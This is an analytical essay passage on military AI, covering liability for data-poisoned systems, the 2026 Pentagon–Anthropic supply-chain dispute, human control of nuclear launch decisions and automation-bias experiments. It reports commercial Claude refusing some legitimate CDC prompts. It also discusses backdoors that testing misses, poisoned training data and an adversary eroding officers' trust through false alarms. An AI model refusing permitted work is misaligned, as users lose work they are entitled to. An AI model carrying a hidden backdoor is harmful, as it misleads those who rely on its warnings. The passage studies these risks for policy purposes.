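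Lawyers also differ over how to treat autonomous systems. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) suggests that if armed forces ever field certain autonomous systems, it might be fairer to treat them as agents of the state, so that their conduct counts as the state's own. This problem is smaller with decision support because the official who gives the order already acts for the state, but that doesn't settle whether bad advice from the system excuses the order.

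Strict liability would give governments a strong reason to avoid unreliable systems, and victims would not have to investigate a foreign army's software. But it would treat a government that had taken every precaution the same as one that had taken none. The reasonableness test rewards care, but it also gives a careless government a reason to blame hackers. Requiring the government to prove its claim reduces that temptation. The law may also be able to excuse the mistake and still require compensation, although lawyers disagree about this as well. That combination seems fairer to the passengers on the cruise ship, who did nothing to cause either the data poisoning or the mistake.

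The state that poisoned the data may be responsible too. Deeks thinks few lawyers would call the tampering itself a use of force, though it would probably violate the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The case is more serious if that state could foresee that the system would fire on someone. During a war, sabotaging an enemy's weapons may be lawful, but the state doing it must still take care to protect civilians.

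A problem with the proposal to poison adversaries' AI in secret is that an attacker who makes a model less reliable may not be able to control which mistakes it makes or whom they harm. Hoffman and Kim want governments to show restraint in attacking AI systems when there is a significant risk of escalation. The attacker also has a selfish reason for restraint, since a poisoned warning system might wrongly report an attack by the state that poisoned it.

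## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic's ordinary influence over its language model, Claude, as a security risk. A developer openly chooses its model's training data and decides how the model should behave, whereas an attacker has to slip false examples into that data. The dispute began over two limits on Claude's use that Anthropic defended as safety measures.

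### From contract talks to a designation

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin wrote in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that by the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had a version called Claude Gov, which had fewer restrictions than the commercial product. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks a target without a person's decision.

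In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, while both sides argued their case in public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts |
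| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces the designation |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove the products within 180 days |
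| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court rules for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He warned that if the company did not agree, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

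Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products. The Iran war began the day after his announcement, so the military was relying on Claude, through Maven, just after its leaders had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### What the designation does

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation. The older law is section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under that act.

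| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

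Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The 2018 act also normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but an agency head can delay this in an urgent case.

A designation allows the Pentagon to refuse a supplier's products and to bar contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Hegseth went much further, announcing that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin found nothing in section 3252 that allowed this. Even the narrower exclusion can affect a contractor's other work, because the contractor may not want to maintain separate software for the Pentagon. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether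 to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with questions or doubts.

### The Pentagon's case and the evidence

Michael set out the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. The Pentagon would then, he wrote, be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, sought an "approval role" in operations, became more hostile in the press and questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

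The approval role refers to a meeting in December 2025 at which, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin describes this as an offer to relax the rules. It may have been, but an officer under attack would have little time to wait for the company's decision.

The operation was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports, which Anthropic submitted to the court, that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use, and Lin found no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop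 it.

Whether Anthropic could have stopped it depends on which of its safeguards one considers.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes what the model will and won't do | Also shapes the model, though Anthropic adapts it for government work |
| Monitoring | Can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
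| Usage policy | A contract with the user | A contract that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing |

Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to a military system. The model does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before approving. Michael's most alarming scenario, in which the company interferes with Claude during a battle, therefore had no support. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

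Its lawyers then relied on a different danger, that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral or political judgements into a future model before delivery. This is technically possible, since ordinary tests can miss a backdoor and nobody is better placed than the developer to create one. But every other supplier could do the same, and Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had tried to interfere with military operations or planned to.

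Fear of secret changes is also a weak reason for the Pentagon to insist on "all lawful uses", because a company willing to sabotage its product could sign that clause and still sabotage it. Lin similarly noted that, on the government's own account, accepting the terms would not have removed the risk.

### The California ruling

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair hearing before acting, that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk, and that the designation was arbitrary. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

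Lin relied heavily on what officials had written to assess the motive for the designation. Hegseth's announcement condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had increased. On 4 March, two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

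Lin concluded that officials did not really fear sabotage. That seems right, since officials who suspected Anthropic of sabotage probably would not have hurried to sign a contract with it. The Pentagon may simply have valued Claude and objected to the terms. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude also fits this explanation.

The exclusion continued after the ruling, which did not cover the designation under the 2018 act. In April the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

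### The appeals court's reasoning

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and in his view this was enough to meet the 2018 act's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, the majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling a product skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow a function. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

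In response to the evidence that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, the majority said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The military could keep an old, tested model, but that model would gradually fall behind newer ones, including its adversaries'. To stay current, the military has to keep accepting new models from the supplier.

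Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. In the best-documented case, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that a safety limit can block legitimate work, but it is weak evidence of how often Claude Gov would do so.

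Anthropic argued that less drastic measures were available. The majority replied that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. This argument has some force, because the Pentagon could cancel its own agreement with Anthropic and still depend on Claude through other companies' software.

The two courts reached opposite conclusions on free speech from much of the same record. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which found no causal link between the company's advocacy and the designation. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025 and acted against it only after it refused the contract term.

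The timing cannot settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Michael's memo is better evidence. It cites both the contract terms and the company's conduct in the press as reasons. This supports the majority's view that the terms mattered but is hard to reconcile with the finding that the speech played no part.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

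Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress wrote the 2018 act to stop hostile people who subvert products by deception. She noted that the words around "manipulate" include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being deemed a national security threat.

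The wording gives each side some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But almost every software company skilfully arranges its product and declines to offer some functions, so the majority's definition could cover nearly all of them. A supplier's main remaining protection would be the requirement that exclusion be necessary for national security, and the majority gave the Pentagon considerable deference on that question.

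On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full court, to reconsider the decision. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that Congress required. The majority had considered any such error harmless because the company later received the evidence, responded and lost.

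The court had apparently not acted on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 act stands.

### Reliability, control and limits

The dispute combines questions about whether the model works, how much power its supplier has and who decides how it may be used. Suppose an air-defence officer wants Claude to direct guns against a swarm of drones without human approval. Claude might mistake a rescue helicopter for a drone, which is a problem of technical reliability. It might refuse because Anthropic trained it to, which is a problem of supplier control. Or it might be able to do the job although the contract forbids it, which raises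 the question of who should set the limits. Anthropic could not enforce such a contract while the model is in use, because it cannot see or block Claude Gov's prompts.

Anthropic's case is strongest on reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and he said publicly that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Crane manufacturers similarly set maximum loads, and customers would not normally call this a veto over their building work. In Touchent's simulated crisis, one added instruction sharply raised Claude Sonnet's rate of nuclear launches, which is independent evidence that Claude's decisions can be unstable.

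At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both saw this unreliability as a reason for the Pentagon to worry, and they were right that a commander should. But it is a reason to restrict how the military uses such models, as Anthropic proposed. Replacing Claude with another company's model would not solve the problem.

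The government's best argument concerns the supplier's control over the technology. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeal, argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology, or to attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. A commander who has trained a unit around one model needs to know that the next version will still do the job. The supplier's good intentions do not help if that version refuses an urgent and lawful request. An intruder or a foreign agent inside the company could also exploit the company's control over training.

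This risk exists with any supplier, including one that accepts "all lawful uses", because it too trains its models and can change them. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by keeping a tested copy of each model, requiring notice of changes and maintaining a second supplier. The Army's trouble inspecting the software in its new command system suggests that the Pentagon would also need stronger contractual rights. Excluding one company removes its influence over future military models but provides none of these protections.

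The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A private company answers to its owners and customers, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. If every supplier added its own moral conditions, officers might have to check several companies' policies before using one system.

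Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but claimed the right to refuse to sell its product for some purposes, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also argued that "lawful" is too weak a standard for surveillance, because legislators wrote the existing laws before AI could analyse so much information about so many people. This concern is reasonable, but it is an argument for changing the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such objections. A limit in one company's contract does little for safety if the customer can buy the same capability elsewhere, whereas a law passed by Congress would apply to every supplier.

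### What the case means for advice about war

Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have stopped the government from using Claude to help decide whether to start a war. The terms allowed Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, and a person would still have made the decision. The rulings concern procurement and free speech, so they do not address how far a president should trust Claude's advice.

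Supplier control still matters when a model gives advice, though perhaps less obviously than when it operates weapons. An operator knows at once if a model refuses to fire, but a leader reading a fluent summary may not notice that training has made the model slightly too cautious or slightly too willing to recommend force. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that include avoiding harm and respecting political freedom. Other companies' training also gives their models tendencies, whether or not the companies publish their principles. Replacing Claude would therefore replace one supplier's influence with another's, and officials who had learned Claude's habits would have to learn those of a new model, possibly during a war.

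The majority's definition could also cover safety limits on advice. A supplier whose military model refused to advise on using nuclear weapons, as some of Touchent's models did, would be declining to allow a function, even if its reasons were sensible. The defence secretary could exclude the supplier only after finding this necessary, but the supplier would have to consider that possibility before delivering the model.

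Suppliers may become less candid as a result. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about dangerous uses of the technology. A government depends partly on the developer to explain where a model fails, because there are so few real cases on which to test an AI adviser. A developer that has watched this dispute may be slower to admit a weakness if admitting it would mean asking for a limit on the model's use.

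## Human control of nuclear decisions

Before the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over which limits a supplier may set, several governments had already promised that a human would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Supporters hope this person would catch a false warning, whether a fault or an adversary caused it. Whether they would depends on what the promises cover and how well people recognise bad advice.

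### What governments have promised

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise to maintain human control of nuclear decisions when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. The exact wording is in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point. The one-sentence statement does not define human control or give either country a way to check the other's compliance.

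Congress put a related principle into the annual defence act a month later. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement that people act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The UN General Assembly first addressed the subject in 2025, in the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which covers all of nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution passed on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the Assembly's voting record. No nuclear-weapon state voted for it (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026), and the United States and Russia opposed it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.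 The resolution also quotes a policy that France and the United Kingdom share.

| Commitment | What a human must control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| US defence act, section 1638 | "execution of decisions by the President" | Law |
| French and British policy | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | National policy |
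| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | Not binding |
| US Senate committee draft, 2026 | Any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Not law by mid-October 2026 |

The Senate draft is the main attempt in 2026 to turn the promise into a legal prohibition. The Armed Services Committee approved it on 10 June as part of the next defence act, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with the Senate committee's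 text.

Diplomacy moved more slowly. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), UN members met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for the first meeting under UN auspices on military AI in general. The meeting was only an informal exchange of views, but the United Nations recorded five votes against the resolution that set it up, four of them from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, North Korea and Israel.

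### The warnings behind the decision

Most of these promises concern the last step, when someone orders or carries out a launch, but AI is already used in earlier steps. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission, "enabling the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams" (quoted in a July speech by Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). The commander did not say that these data streams included warnings of attack, but the US-China statement would not prevent the use of AI to interpret such warnings.

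Suppose a model classifies a faint radar track as a missile, a second model estimates where it will land, and a language model summarizes both results in three sentences. An aide reads the summary to the president, who orders a launch, and officers carry out the order. Because humans made and carried out the decision, the United States would have kept its promise to China and complied with section 1638, even if the track was a flock of birds or a signal forged by an adversary.

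Congress wrote in Section 1638 that AI could strengthen the security of early warning networks. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while humans keep the final authority. The text is narrower than this description, since protecting a network from intruders is different from interpreting what its sensors detect, but it does not prohibit using AI for interpretation.

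The French and British wording goes further because it includes "informing" a decision. A strict reading would require human control over the analysis as well as the launch. But the policy refers to "human control and involvement", and an analyst who forwards a summary is involved even without checking it.

The UN resolution comes closest to covering faults and attacks together. The Assembly listed "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" among the weaknesses of AI that could lead to the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It also expressed concern that AI could distort the information around a decision and shorten the time for making it. The Assembly asked nuclear-armed states for human "control and oversight" but didn't explain what an overseer would need to see or be able to do. Arms Control Today reports that former military officials and other experts similarly fear that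 false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decisions.

The narrower promises are still worth having. If no machine can order a launch, neither a software fault nor an intruder can start a nuclear war by that route alone. Rival governments can also make such a promise without revealing how their warning systems work, which may be why China and the United States agreed on it. Banning AI from the analysis would have drawbacks, because human analysts also miss things, especially when they have more data than they can read.

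A promise that a human will make the final decision can make the earlier steps look safer than they are. In Small Wars Journal, Oyer and O'Shaughnessy quote Tsotniashvili, a critic of the 2027 defence bill, who thinks that without ways to hold people accountable, the bill may preserve "the appearance of human control" while the substance erodes. He was discussing the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, but his point applies at least as well to a president who has only minutes to read a summary.

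### Zala's limits on warning data

Benjamin Zala would accept AI in the analysis of warning data, but he proposes that states use the results mainly to plan how to evade an attack and to verify arms control agreements.

A simple rule shows why the use matters so much. Let *C* be the harm from acting on a false warning and *B* the harm that acting on a true one would prevent. Acting makes sense only if the chance that the warning is true exceeds a threshold:

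threshold = *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Moving a submarine out of port on a false warning wastes fuel and deprives the crew of sleep. If that harm, *C*, is 1 and the harm prevented by moving it on a true warning, *B*, is 500, the threshold is about 0.2 per cent. Launching missiles on a false warning would start a nuclear war. If that would do ten times as much harm as a launch on a true warning could prevent, the threshold is about 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, but under them a warning with a 1 per cent chance of being true, like the alarm in the earlier missile-warning example, would justify moving the submarine and fall far below the threshold for a launch.

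The threshold does not depend on why a warning is false. A state that followed Zala's advice would lose little if its software misread sunlight on clouds, and an adversary who forged a warning would gain little from it. This is an advantage over safeguards that work only once someone has identified the cause. Arms control verification has a similar advantage, since inspectors can spend weeks on a suspicious image and ask the other side about it. But there is less to verify now because New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired earlier in 2026, as Kimball noted in the same speech.

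The proposal has weak points. Missiles in fixed silos cannot evade an attack as submarines and mobile launchers can, so a government that relies on launching them before they are hit will not want to stop using warning data to decide whether to launch. Evasion can also look like preparation for war. An adversary might even forge a warning to see where the mobile launchers go.

The limit would also be very hard to enforce. No outsider could see what a government did with its data, and a leader who has heard an AI-assisted warning cannot disregard it when deciding whether to launch. The limit would probably work best as a rule for staff, set in advance, about which warnings may start which procedures.

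### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

With all of these safeguards, a person still has to judge whether the machine is right. That person can err by trusting the machine too much (automation bias) or by rejecting sound advice because it comes from a computer (algorithm aversion). Most public worry is about automation bias.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the first large experiment on trust in AI advice in a national security setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia, with only city residents in the last two. Participants identified aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of it, those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and those with the most experience did better. Horowitz and Kahn compared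 this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. The survey dates from 2022, when far fewer people had used a language model, so the levels of trust it found are probably out of date.

The earlier survey also included few people like those who would handle a military warning. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) therefore gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who are training to be Army officers. In May 2025, they emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

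Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. In the others, they received no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

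To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
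| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful, because the second includes rounds in which the AI was right and following it could not have caused an error. The third row also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. On either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI. This is good evidence against the common assumption that military people will follow any recommendation on the screen.

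The experiment is weaker evidence about why the two groups differed. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but they say the experiment cannot prove it. The public's practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have a good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools had become much more familiar.

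The cadets' opinions fit the idea that they had thought about AI's limits. They were more excited about AI than the public but also more worried about its dangers. The public was more likely to agree than disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, by 27 percentage points, while the cadets were more likely to disagree, by 7 points.

The figure for algorithm aversion is much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed incorrect advice. But they counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the number of rounds in the table matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The AI was right about half the time, so if the 45 per cent figure measured aversion, people would have rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations.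 More likely, many had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how common distrust is, or whether military training reduces it.

### From an aircraft quiz to a nuclear crisis

A cadet identifying aircraft in a survey is in a very different position from a president responding to a missile warning. One difference, which Kahn and colleagues raise, is that an organisation can require people to trust a system more than it deserves. If standing procedure requires an officer to act on the computer's output, the officer's good judgement may never affect the decision. The US Strategic Air Command's alert procedure worked this way in June 1980.

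Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators of the Israeli military's Lavender system had only seconds to judge each target were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. At least one officer's account to +972 conflicts with this. Both explanations can be true, since commanders who accept a high error rate have little reason to give their staff more time.

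The cadets also had only seconds, so the result shows that some people can resist bad advice under time pressure. But their question was easy to check because everything they needed was in the picture and the guide beside it. A president cannot compare a missile warning with a picture of the missile, and has to rely on people and machines that have already interpreted the data. The harder rounds of the experiment, in which an important feature was completely hidden, come closest to this situation, but the researchers left them out of this analysis because nobody could tell whether the advice was right.

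The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. When no advice came, the survey moved on to the next aircraft. In early warning, such an error would be a missed attack. The reported reliance on Maven at Minab was closer to an error of omission than to the situations the cadets faced.

Nobody in the survey was frightened, and wrong answers had no consequences. Fear might make people rely on the machine more heavily or ignore it. The participants also worked alone, while a real warning passes through several people, who may correct each other or assume that someone else has checked. The researchers want to test career officers, other branches of the military and teams. Heads of government would be even more important to test, but much harder to recruit. They are usually older than the cadets, and many have had no military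 or technical training.

The form of the advice may also matter. The cadets in the aircraft quiz received a one-word identification, but a leader is more likely to read prose. Erskine and Miller raise two concerns that the quiz could not have tested. They argue that because language models write as if they were reasoning and weighing evidence, users may credit them with more judgement than they have and defer to them more. They also worry that leaders will treat a model as something that can share the blame for a decision to go to war.

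### Trust as a target

People who trust the system too much miss both faults and deceptions, because they accept its output without looking for the evidence that would expose either. General distrust protects against both, but it also leads people to dismiss true warnings.

People can also die when operators distrust a system that is correct. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. A rule that humans must overrule the computer whenever they have doubts would not have prevented these deaths.

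A system's good performance can make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. For ordinary faults, the more accurate system may still be better. Suppose one system is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and its users catch half of the errors, so 5 get through. A more accurate system is wrong in 1 of 100 cases, so even if its less attentive users catch only a tenth of its errors, about 0.9 get through.

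A single error planted by an adversary would get past users of the first system half the time and users of the second 90 per cent of the time. The improvement that made the second system safer against faults would therefore also make its users easier to deceive, if the adversary could still tamper with it.

The cadets' behaviour suggests how this might happen even among careful people. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' greater reliance on tested advisers as well-judged trust, and with ordinary faults it usually would be. In the experiment, however, the description did not predict whether the advice was right, because the researchers had decided that at random. A backdoor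 that testers did not find would put users in a similar position, since the system's good test record would not show how it behaved when an attacker triggered the backdoor.

An adversary planning an attack might prefer to make officers distrust their warning system. It could cause a false alarm every week for several months, let officers find each time that nothing had happened, and attack once they had begun to treat alarms as a nuisance. Their distrust would be rational, because the adversary would have made the system less trustworthy. Petrov had good reason to doubt a new satellite system in 1983, and he was right, but an officer who had learned to doubt every alarm would have called it false even if the missiles had been real.

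An adversary could sometimes undermine trust in the system without having access to it, either by publicising a genuine flaw or by leaking forged evidence that it had poisoned the training data years earlier. If the evidence was forged, the owner might stop trusting a model that worked well, and could need weeks of testing to confirm that nothing was wrong.

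## Proposals to assure safety and security together

A government that already had good evidence of how its system worked could find out faster whether someone had tampered with it. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, want armed forces to gather such evidence before they use a system. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), they argue that military AI should have to meet risk thresholds, as nuclear power stations and other dangerous technologies do.

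Some critics think that talk of an AI race with China has led armed forces to accept general tests of what a model can do, which reveal little about how it would fail in a particular job. As a result, they argue, nobody properly examines the supply chain, even though many military systems share their underlying models with commercial products. An adversary who finds a weakness in the commercial version may have found one in the military version too.

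Their main example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI. It ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". In 2023 the Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial language models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

Khlaaf and West also write that military safety standards would easily have revealed these risks. This seems too optimistic about backdoors, because tests that don't include the trigger will usually miss them.

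### How safe is safe enough

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone has to act and below which society may accept the risk. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Chauncey Starr (1981) proposed an upper limit and a lower design target for nuclear power stations. The limit was 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, about the risk that people accept in ordinary life. Designers would aim for 10⁻⁸, so that the real risk would probably stay below the limit even if their estimates were wrong.

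Khlaaf and West quote the design target in a footnote as "10⁻⁸ (0.1 deaths/yr/million)", but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths a year per million people. The same mistake is in the abstract of Starr's article. He probably meant 10⁻⁸, because he described the target as about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards, which fits if those hazards kill about one person in a million each year. Solomon and Nelson's *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1982) also takes the target to be 10⁻⁸. Among 100,000 people living near a reactor, a risk of 10⁻⁸ means one death in a thousand years, while 0.1 per million would mean one in a hundred years.

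Starr's upper limit would be far too high for advice about war. Suppose a mistaken war would kill 1 per cent of a country's people. An AI adviser that caused such a war once a century, on average, would add a risk of 10⁻⁴ per person per year and would just meet the limit. To meet the design target, it could cause no more than one every million years, on average.

A limit on each person's risk also treats many separate deaths and one catastrophe as equally bad. In 1980, advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed giving extra weight to accidents with many early deaths, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. A threshold for advice on war would need a similar weighting.

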